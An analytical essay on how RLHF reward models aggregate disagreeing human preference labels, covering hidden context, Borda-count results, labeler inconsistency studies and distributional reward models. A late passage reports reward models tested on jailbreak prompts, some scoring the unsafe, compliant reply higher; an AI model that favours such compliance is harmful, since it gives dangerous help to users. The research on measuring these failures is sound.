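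Premise 4, that training keeps no record of which question each labeler settled on, therefore depends both on the data collected and on how developers use it. A plain Bradley-Terry reward model uses nothing from the right-hand column. Bai and colleagues used the strength of each preference only to drop the weakest comparisons. Written reasons are more promising, since a labeler who writes "easier for a child to follow" has revealed which reader they had in mind.

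Such reasons are harder to use than to collect. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to write a justification before naming the better reply and another to name it directly. On a standard benchmark, the first scored 88.1% and the second 90.0%. The benchmark tests whether a model picks the reply that the benchmark's creators consider better, so it doesn't measure whether the model knows whom a reply would suit.

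Wang and colleagues also removed pairs on which labelers disagreed, dropping 10% because the ratings were too far apart and another 22% because the average rating was near zero. This filtering makes sense if disagreement is error. But if labelers disagreed because some imagined the response was for a child and others for a physicist, the filtering removes the pairs on which context matters most, and the remaining dataset looks less dependent on context than people's judgments are.

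### One score for mixed uses

A developer could reply that the missing context is not a defect. A general assistant has to answer the sky question for children, students and people settling a bet, often without knowing which of them is asking. Labels that average over all these uses may therefore be a better target than labels for any one of them, and telling labelers to imagine a child would make the assistant worse for everyone else.

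Pitis and colleagues supply the mathematics for such a defense, although they go on to argue for stating the context. In their model, a prompt only partly specifies what the user wants, so each prompt comes with a range of possible intents. The value of a reply is its average value over them:

value of reply = sum over intents of (share of users with that intent × value of the reply for that intent)

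Suppose the flashlight reply is worth 9 points to a child and 4 to a physics student, and the scientific reply is worth 2 to a child and 8 to a student. If three quarters of the people asking are children, the flashlight reply averages 7.75 points and the scientific reply averages 3.5. An assistant that can't tell who is asking should therefore give the flashlight reply, even though students would get more from the scientific one.

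The defense is sound only if the labels reflect the right mixture of people and purposes, since the scientific reply would win if only a quarter of the people asking were children. Chatbot Arena suits this requirement well because its voters are real users with their own purposes, although people who visit a site for comparing chatbots may not resemble those who use one at work or at school. InstructGPT's prompts came largely from real customers, so the mixture of questions was realistic for that product, but the mixture of purposes behind each question depended on what about 40 contractors imagined.

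The defense also concerns average benefit, but labels record which reply people choose, not how much they benefit from it. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who ask about potassium are doctors who slightly prefer the technical reply, and 40 are patients who might miss the advice to call someone today. If each chose for themselves, the technical reply would win 60 to 40. But the patients have far more to lose, so the other reply could easily have the higher average benefit. Pitis and colleagues note that standard RLHF does not maximize average benefit, even though their formula does. Ouyang and colleagues say of their own method that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority group, and that labelers from that group may deserve more weight.

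Averaging a reward score over possible contexts makes sense only for details the assistant can't find out. Many assistants work inside a product whose developer has already described the users, and other assistants can ask the user. In a reading app for six-year-olds, a score averaged over children and physicists is a poor guide to which reply the app should give.

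## What an ambiguous label records

When one labeler picks the flashlight reply about the sky and another picks the scientific one, the dataset records two opposite labels but not the reasons for them. The request may have been unclear, so one labeler pictured a child and the other a physics student. Both may have pictured the same child but had different tastes, with one loving analogies and the other finding them condescending. One labeler may have made a mistake, perhaps by clicking the wrong reply. Or one may have had no settled preference and picked a reply because the task required it.

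A pairwise label looks the same in all four cases, but a developer who could go back to the labelers could often tell which case applied.

| Source of the split | If the same person judges the pair again | If the developer names the reader | What a thousand more labels would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Same choice, if they picture the same reader | Labelers mostly agree | How many labelers picture each reader |
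| Differing tastes | Same choice | The split remains | How common each taste is |
| Mistake | Usually the other choice | Slips continue at the same rate | Which reply is better |
| No settled preference | Either choice, depending on wording, order or mood | Some labelers now have a basis for choosing | How this way of asking tilts the choice |

In its usual interpretation, the Bradley-Terry model treats every split as the result of mistakes. Each reply has one true score, and labelers sometimes choose the reply with the lower one. Random slips fit this picture well. Suppose every labeler knows that 17 times 24 is 408, but 10% of clicks land on 418 by accident. Then 90% of the labels favor 408, and the best-fitting score gap is 2.2. More generally, if a share p of labelers would choose reply A without slips, and a share e of all clicks go wrong at random, then

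share of labels for A = e + (1 − 2e) × p

Mistaken clicks pull the share of labels favoring a response toward 50%, but never past it as long as fewer than half of the clicks are wrong. The gap between the learned reward scores is then too small but has the right sign, and more labels make the developer more certain of that sign.

Extra labels don't help in the same way with the other three sources, because there is no single right order to find. If 20 labelers chose the scientific reply because they pictured a student, a thousand more labels would only give a more precise estimate of how many people picture a student. Some mistakes are also systematic rather than random. When a reply contains a physics error written in confident prose, most labelers may miss it, and more labelers of the same kind will miss it too.

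### Disagreement treated as noise

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took the usual view that people's choices are a noisy version of an underlying truth. They cited agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and of about 73% among OpenAI's training labelers. To find the bad labels, they trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, shuffling the order each time, and averaged the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. For about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected reply higher, even though they had trained on those labels.

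They called a label incorrect if its average was clearly negative and ambiguous if it was near zero. In one ambiguous pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want. They reversed the incorrect labels. For the ambiguous ones, they used label smoothing, which trains the model as if each label had, say, a 90% chance of being right. At 90%, widening a score gap beyond 2.2 does not reduce the training loss.

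Reversing the labels improved the reward model's results, and some of those labels were surely mistakes. But the method can't distinguish a careless labeler from one with an unusual but stable preference, since both choose replies that are unexpected given the rest of the data. The improvement doesn't show which labels were mistakes either, because Wang and colleagues used a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned, so a higher score partly reflects closer agreement with GPT-4.

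Learning theory offers another reason to dislike close votes. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the true reward that a system loses by always choosing the reply with the highest learned score:

lost reward ≤ constant × (squared error of the scores)^(1 / (3 − 2α))

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best reply rarely wins narrowly. Ignoring the constant, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 when α is 0, about 0.03 when α is 0.5, and close to 0.001 as α approaches 1. Clear choices therefore make learning much easier. However, the theorem assumes each reply has one true reward, so it doesn't apply to an even vote between parents and physics teachers, where more careful labeling by the same people wouldn't make the result any clearer.

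### What labelers disagree about

Splits like this are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels for two datasets whose developers had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, with four labelers each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including high-disagreement pairs that its public version omits, with three to five labelers each. MultiPref's labelers compared the two replies directly, could call a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's labelers rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

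A pair counted as diverging if labelers disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Labelers had significant preferences for opposite replies in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

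Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What the labelers disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
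| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to hold back on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to say the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a reply has an error, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

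One unclear prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a kind of database. One reply introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable ways to play the part. In an example about complexity, similar to the sky question, someone has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wants an explanation, and the two replies differ in how much quantum mechanics they include. By contrast, a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" leaves little to clarify, and labelers simply prefer different replies.

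Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than labeler error. This is plausible, but their method can't fully support it, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and replies without asking the labelers. Nearly any two replies differ in length, so verbosity can seem to explain a disagreement even if one of the labels was a random click. None of the ten causes covers a labeler who had no preference. When three of the researchers independently sorted a fresh sample of 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.

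### Decisive scores for contested pairs

A reward model that predicted choices well would give the two replies in a contested pair similar scores. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models, using either one combined label per pair or every individual label, and checked them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One of the models learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings from the combined labels. The table shows the average gap between its scores for the two replies.

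| Pairs on which labelers... | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| agreed that one reply was better | 1.57 |
| mostly called a tie | 0.86 |
| diverged | 1.22 |
| diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on diverging pairs as similar to those on agreed preferences. That slightly overstates the result for this model, whose average gap on diverging pairs is about halfway between those for ties and agreed preferences. The last row is evidence against reading a gap as a measure of how far people lean toward one reply, because the gaps were larger where labelers felt strongly in both directions than on diverging pairs in general.

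Bradley-Terry models show the same pattern. Combining labels by majority vote explains part of it, because it turns a three-to-one vote into a plain win. But training on every label didn't solve the problem. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, a developer who guessed that the pair with the smaller score gap was the contested one would have been right 44% of the time on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2, both below the 50% expected by chance.

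AI labelers show a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge MultiPref's pairs using a popular benchmark's instructions. It named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts on another benchmark. Six were unclear requests to which some model had responded by asking what the user meant, and the AI judge marked that response down in five of them. A clarifying question is often the best response to an unclear request, so labels from such a judge would discourage models from asking one when they should.

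### Giving each reply a spread

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs two numbers for each reply, an average reward μ and a spread σ. The spread is the standard deviation of the reward across labelers. The difference between the rewards of two replies then follows a bell curve centered on μ(A) − μ(B), with the standard deviation

√(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B))

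Here ρ accounts for people judging similar replies similarly, and during training it depends on how many labelers called the pair a tie. Differences between −0.5 and 0.5 count as ties, differences of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as slight preferences, and larger ones as significant preferences. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of labelers who give that label, and training moves these predictions toward the actual shares.

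This lets the model distinguish an even vote by indifferent labelers from an even vote by parents and physics teachers who are firmly divided. If both replies have the same average score and ρ is 0, the model can represent the indifferent labelers with a spread of 0.2 and the divided ones with a spread of 2.

| Predicted label | Spread of 0.2 | Spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flashlight reply significantly better | 0% | 30% |
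| Flashlight reply slightly better | 4% | 13% |
| Tie | 92% | 14% |
| Scientific reply slightly better | 4% | 13% |
| Scientific reply significantly better | 0% | 30% |

On real data, the new model predicted labelers' choices as well as a Bradley-Terry model did, with about 66% accuracy on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. Given one contested and one agreed pair, it identified the contested one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A related model, which predicts how labelers' ratings of a reply will spread over the five-point scale, did so 65% of the time on HelpSteer2. All three results are modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

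They also depend on richer labels. An earlier version, which trained only on which reply won and ignored ties and how strong each preference was, did worse at both tasks. In the example above, wins alone are evenly split in both columns, so they contain no information about the spread. Even an accurate spread shows only that people will disagree, not why. It would be equally wide if labelers pictured different readers or if they pictured the same reader but had opposite tastes. Naming the reader would help in the first case but do little in the second.

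### Answers with no opinion behind them

People often answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In a 1964 study of American voters, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same questions at different times. On several issues the answers were only weakly related, as if many respondents had picked one at random each time. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a great deal when "don't know" is an option. Most preference datasets have no similar option except ties.

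The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in a 1995 article on constructed preferences. People often form the reason for their answer on the spot, from whatever the question draws their attention to. They may choose A over B but give B the higher rating, or judge a treatment differently when told that 90% of patients survive rather than that 10% die. In an older experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and favored the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by nonexistent differences between the stockings, and none mentioned position.

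Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to preference data. They sort labelers' responses into four types and suggest how to recognize and handle each.

| Type of response | How it comes about | Sign to look for | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeler has no preference but answers anyway | The answer changes when the same item comes up later | Drop it or give it less weight |
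| Constructed preference | The labeler forms a view from whatever stands out | The answer changes with the wording | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The labeler misunderstands the task or doesn't read the reply | The answer changes with the order, or an obvious failure scores well | Fix the task or screen the labelers |
| Genuine preference | The labeler has a real view, which may be weak | The answer survives all these changes | Train on it |

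These tests all detect inconsistency, so other methods are needed to find labelers who each interpret a request consistently but differently from one another. One such method is to interview them about how they understood the question.

### The same labeler asked twice

The PRISM dataset contains accidental repeats, in which one participant rated the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, and by 35 on average. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts, and 1 as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

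A participant wrote "Hello", the model answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this a non-attitude because a greeting gives people almost nothing to have a preference about. Another case involved a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54. The researchers count these scores as constructed. Such an answer seems balanced from one point of view and evasive from another. In an example of a measurement artifact, the same participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's question.

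Sorting the cases this way takes much judgment. The researchers classified all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to help decide what counts as a non-attitude, so this pattern partly results from their method. They also started from ratings that already conflicted, so the share of non-attitudes they found, 25 out of 44, doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

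Some of the changed scores may have been reasonable, because PRISM participants often rated several replies side by side. A plain greeting might look poor next to a warmer one but fine next to an error message. In another repeated exchange, a user thanked the model for some advice and it replied "You're welcome", which scored 100 and 50. A participant could have been rating the advice. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but do not mention matching the rest of the conversation or the competing replies. Differences in that context could explain some of the score changes that look like a missing opinion.

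To measure the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, which differed in substance, people rated the prompt judged worse as clearly less harmful in 8% of cases. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and seven pairs are a small basis for estimating general rates.

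In a separate analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the labelers with high inconsistency from PluriHarms, and the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They emphasize this figure most, and it gives developers good reason to worry. The more consistent labelers also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average.

"Inconsistency" here measures how widely a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of prompts that the same person rated. It doesn't mean that people changed their minds. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful labeler who gives 5 to a question about keeping children safe online and 95 to a request for help exploiting them will have widely spread ratings on that theme, while someone who gives everything 90 will look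 consistent. Ratings near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which could partly explain why "consistent" labelers seem stricter.

The comparison used simulated panels of five labelers. According to the paper's appendix, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the labelers, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. So the choice of labelers affects the verdicts, but the 18.6% doesn't measure how many verdicts rest on non-attitudes.

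### When labelers don't notice a swapped choice

The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms concerns ratings of single items, and comparing two replies may be easier. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested pairwise choices by adapting an experiment in which psychologists secretly swapped the photograph of a face that people had just chosen. Fifty online participants read a conversation, saw two replies side by side, and picked the better one. A new page then showed their choice and asked them to justify it, but four times per person it instead showed the reply they had rejected.

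The participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a reply that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected reply for its accuracy, although it said Lucifer was a planet.

This is strong evidence that people don't hold their reasons very firmly, but weaker evidence that they had none. The page showed participants one reply, with nothing to compare it to, and told them they had selected it. Some wrote justifications that fit their original choice, so they evidently remembered something. The swap also came after the click that a real project would record. The participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs, from Anthropic's data, only 56% of the time, which is perhaps more telling.

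Wu also measured how bad labels affect a reward model, which Ghafouri and colleagues did not. Reversing random labels in Anthropic's data shrank the score gaps. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the gaps in a small model, and reversing 33% halved them in a larger one. Reversing 10% lowered the small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice.

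When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences, the reward models kept most of what they had learned, but reversing the closest 30% nearly wiped it out. Unsettled preferences are probably most common on close pairs, so they could do more damage than the same number of random labeling errors. Still, people without a preference would get only about half of the close pairs "wrong", whereas Wu reversed all of them, and no one has yet run the test with labels from such people.

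### Whether better statistics would solve the problem

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer statistical models can account for these problems. A developer could estimate how reliable each labeler is and how contested each pair is, as Zhang's model does to some extent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such tools exist but argue that the types of response need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no preference to recover, while a constructed preference may be informative if the developer knows how the question was worded.

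That answer is convincing. A more basic difficulty is that richer models need data many datasets lack, such as repeated labels, ties and labeler identities. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that pooled pairwise labels can't reveal subgroups with conflicting preferences, no matter how large the sample is.

Random labeling errors average out in a large dataset, as the formula above shows, but a bias that labelers share does not. If people without an opinion choose the reply on the left 60% of the time, collecting more labels will only estimate that 60% more precisely. Developers can cancel this bias by showing each reply on the left half the time, but they can't cancel a length bias this way, because a reply's length is the same on either side.

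Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of the inconsistency, and better screening might reduce it. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who will be inconsistent. But a person can pass an attention check and still give little attention to a greeting, so inattention may explain quite a few of the PRISM cases. A developer can't tell from a single label whether the labeler was bored or had no opinion.

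### Different answers or different questions

Premise 3 of the argument against descriptive meaning is that different labelers settle on different questions. Disagreement alone doesn't prove this, because two people who are both asked which "Jabberwocky" recipe is funnier can answer that same question differently.

The clearest support comes from the pairs where Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to an unclear task or to complexity. In these, labelers seem to have understood the prompt differently or pictured different readers. Such pairs make up at most about 30% of the diverging pairs, since some may have both causes. That is roughly 12% of all pairs in MultiPref and 8% in HelpSteer2. Disagreements about use could be more common than this, because some disagreements about length and format may also be about use. A labeler who picks the short reply may dislike long ones, or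 may be picturing someone reading on a phone.

Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment supports the same conclusion. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, which they couldn't have done if it came from random slips. Nobody has run the equivalent test on a large sample of ordinary preference pairs, which would involve asking labelers whom they pictured as the reader and then having them choose again for a specified reader.

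Premise 3 also assumes that each labeler settles on a question to answer. But the person who scored the Kanye West answer 87 and then 54 may have applied a different standard each time, and someone with no opinion hasn't settled on any question. More accurately, the labels for a substantial minority of pairs record answers to several questions or, in a few cases, to none. On many other pairs, labelers agree enough for a score gap to predict their choices. A developer who has only the scores can't tell which pairs are contested, because small gaps identified them no better than a coin toss in Zhang's tests.

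## How training combines labels given in different contexts

Some labelers picture a child asking about the sky and others picture a physics student, but the flashlight reply gets only one score. Training therefore combines their choices, using a rule that developers never write down. In an idealized setting, that rule is the Borda count, a well-known method of counting votes.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. This includes the reader a labeler has in mind, the labeler's tastes, and the standard they apply. Random mistakes also count, because they can be treated as a context that changes with every choice.

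In their model, each reply has a utility, meaning how good it is, and this can differ from one hidden context to another. A labeler picks the reply with the higher utility in their own context and flips a coin if the two are equal. The training data mix all the contexts together, so even unlimited labels for one pair reveal only one number:

P(A over B) = share of contexts in which A is better + half the share in which A and B are equal

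### The voting rule behind the scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, which is a reply's average rate of winning against the others. They assume that developers have unlimited labels, draw pairs uniformly at random from a fixed pool of replies, and use a reward model that can give each reply any score, regardless of the scores it gives other replies.

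The proof is short. Training adjusts a reply's score until the loss stops falling, which happens when

average predicted win rate of the reply = average actual win rate of the reply

If the flashlight reply wins 70% of its comparisons, training sets its score so that the model's average predicted win rate for it is also 70%. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores and the win rates put the replies in the same order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They also give a version for pools in which some replies appear more often than others, which weights each opponent in proportion to how often it appears.

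### Many small gains against a few large ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a chatbot that advises high-school students on getting into college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the chatbot can offer either essay tips or information about the grant, with these benefits:

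| Reply | Benefit to 80% of users | Benefit to 20% of users | Average benefit | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Grant information | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The grant information does more good on average, but the essay tips are preferred in four comparisons out of five, so training scores them 1.39 higher. This is the same gap as between the flashlight reply and the scientific one. If the grant information were worth 10,000 to the poorer students instead of 10, the labels would stay the same, and so would the gap.

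Real choices are less consistent, and people may choose more reliably when they have more at stake. That would put some information about the strength of their preferences into the labels, but not enough to solve the problem. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives an example in which people choose with Bradley-Terry randomness, 70% of them gain 1 from an option, and the other 30% lose a larger amount. If that loss is 3 or more, the option does harm on average, but standard training still gives it the higher score, however large the loss is.

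### How a third reply reverses the order

When the pool has more than two replies, the order of any two can also depend on which others are in it. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers picture a child and prefer the flashlight reply (A) to the scientific reply (B). The other 40 picture a student and prefer B to A. If the pool contains only these two replies, A scores 0.41 higher than B.

Now the developers add a long-winded version of the scientific reply (C). All the labelers think C is worse than B. From best to worst, those who picture a child rank the replies A, B, C, and those who picture a student rank them B, C, A.

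| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Summed win rates | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flashlight) | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
| B (scientific) | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C (long-winded) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

The scientific reply now ranks first, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. This is because labelers always prefer it to C, while they prefer A to C only 60% of the time.

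B's lead of 0.31 also implies that 58% of labelers would choose B over A, but only 40% do. More labels can't correct this, because no three scores fit all three results. To match the 60% shares, A would have to score 0.41 higher than both B and C. B and C would then have equal scores, yet everyone prefers B to C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases finds the closest available fit, giving more weight to the pairs that labelers compare more often.

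The ranking therefore also depends on how often each reply comes up. If A and B are equally common, A ranks above B as long as C makes up less than a fifth of the pool. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third reply's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with infinite data.

To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the answer options as competing replies. In 20% of the questions, they could change the Borda order by changing only how often each option came up, and in 136 questions this changed the winner. The 20% is only a rough guide, because survey answers aren't chatbot replies and the researchers had to estimate the respondents' preferences with a choice model.

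Near-duplicate replies are likely to cause trouble in practice, since a language model asked the same question many times often gives the same answer in slightly different words. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding near-copies of a reply can noticeably change the learned scores. They address this by giving less weight to replies with many close neighbors. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers must then decide which replies count as close.

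Simplifying the labels before training changes the rule again. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which leads to the Copeland rule. This rule ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. The flashlight reply returns to first place because 60 of the 100 labelers prefer it to each of the others.

Labelers could also restore the flashlight reply by misreporting their views. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this known weakness of the Borda count. If the 60 labelers who picture a child claimed C was better than B, the scientific reply's summed win rates would fall from 1.4 to 0.8. Paid labelers who see one pair at a time have little reason to misreport, but people with a stake in how a model behaves might have one.

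### Rank counts, strength doesn't

Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain a reply's Borda count as the share of the pool it beats in each context, averaged over all contexts. Training rewards a reply for its position in each labeler's ranking, regardless of how strongly the labeler prefers one reply to another.

This isn't always a defect, because the Borda count limits the influence of people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that catering to those people could be quite dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the method as favoring replies with broad support over replies that some people love and others hate. The standard criticism is that it also favors bland replies.

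In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer a long summary, one third strongly prefer a short one, and the last third slightly prefer a medium one. The medium summary has the lowest average utility, 1 point compared with 1.33 for each of the others, but it has the highest Borda count by a tiny margin.

### When the scores follow average utility

Under some conditions, the scores rank replies in the order of their average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider how far each reply's utility in a given context departs from its average over all contexts. If these departures are independent across replies and have the same distribution for every reply, training recovers the right order, except with some unusual distributions. Labelers who misjudge every reply by a random amount of about the same size would satisfy this condition.

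The college example violates it in two ways. First, the benefit of the grant information varies more between users than the benefit of the essay tips. The former is 8 points above its average for a fifth of users and 2 below for the rest, while the latter is always within 0.8 points of its average. Second, the two benefits are linked, because the users who gain from one reply are exactly those who gain nothing from the other. Labels that depend on who a reply is for will often violate it too, since what makes an explanation good for a child tends to make it worse for a physicist.

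Without such a condition, no method can always recover the order of average utility from these comparisons. The proof uses two replies and two possible worlds. Reply A is worth 0 to everyone in both worlds. In the first world, reply B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of 1, so B is better than A. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1, so B is worse. Labelers split 50 to 50 in both worlds, so any method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one.

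This proof assumes that people always choose the reply they value more. Procaccia and colleagues extend the result to Bradley-Terry choices, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any choice model whose probabilities vary smoothly with utility.

An imperfect method may still do reasonably well. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They scale utilities from 0 to 1 and assume people choose according to a Bradley-Terry model, where a higher k means more decisive choices. When k is 5, a person picks a reply that is a full point better 99.3% of the time. At this k, if each person contributes one comparison and there are many replies, the best guarantee any method can give is about 39% of the maximum average utility. The Borda count guarantees at least 16%.

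These figures come from populations designed to be difficult, so typical losses may be much smaller. They also leave out the usual limit on how far a language model may move from its starting point. Adding that limit makes the worst case for RLHF far worse. Nash learning reaches the best possible guarantee. It trains a model to produce replies that hold up in head-to-head comparisons against any rival model, without reducing the comparisons to one score per reply. Gölz and colleagues describe the single score as the utility of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices but may not resemble any real person.

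### What more informative labels could recover

Developers could collect labels that reveal more about the population. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) separate three quantities for each pair of replies: the overall lean toward one reply, the amount of lasting disagreement between people, and the share of responses that really mean "no preference". They prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the first.

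In the 80 to 20 split over the sky replies, as many as 40 of the 100 labelers could have had no preference. If those 40 chose at random, about 20 would have picked each reply, and the other 60 could all have preferred the flashlight reply. Letting labelers abstain would show how many had no preference.

To measure lasting disagreement, developers can ask some people twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that it equals

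2 × (chance that two different labelers disagree − chance that one labeler disagrees with themselves)

The measure is 2 × (½ − 0) = 1, its maximum, for the evenly divided parents and physics teachers, and 2 × (½ − ½) = 0 for labelers who flip coins. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on synthetic data built to match their assumptions. Like any method that repeats a question, the measure can't show whether labelers differ in taste or in the reader they imagine.

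Knowing which labels came from the same person helps in other ways. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per labeler are enough to identify the types of people in the population and the share of each. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that developers can make training reflect any chosen weighting of the labelers' interests if they can weight each labeler's answers separately.

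Someone still has to choose how much weight each person's preferences get. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that even knowing every labeler's preferences completely doesn't settle how to combine them, because that requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Shirali and colleagues favor a plain average across users but accept that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

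### Merging two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on real replies, using Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. A reward model trained on both sets gets no input indicating which task a label came from.

The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 2, a fairly small language model with 7 billion parameters. They tested the models on 187 jailbreak prompts, written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One example is a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Each prompt came with a safe reply and an unsafe one that complied with the request. A second test used ordinary prompts and measured how often the models gave the higher score to the reply that human labelers judged more helpful.

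| Training labels | Unsafe reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The first two models' scores have fairly clear meanings. The helpfulness model gives the higher score to a useful article about cutting down stop signs, as its labels suggest it should, and the harmlessness model is no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The third model gives the higher score to the unsafe reply for a quarter of the prompts, which neither group of labelers was asked for. This shows that merging labels affects the scores, but it isn't specific evidence for the Borda count, since almost any kind of averaging would give a rate between the other two models' rates.

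According to an appendix, the researchers first used Anthropic's original labels, but the merged model could distinguish the two tasks by their prompts. Most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behavior, so the model applied the harmlessness standard to those and the helpfulness standard to ordinary prompts. To hide the context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite standard. The 25.1% figure therefore applies when the prompt gives no clue to which standard was used. It probably overstates the problem in Anthropic's original data, where the prompt usually indicated the standard.

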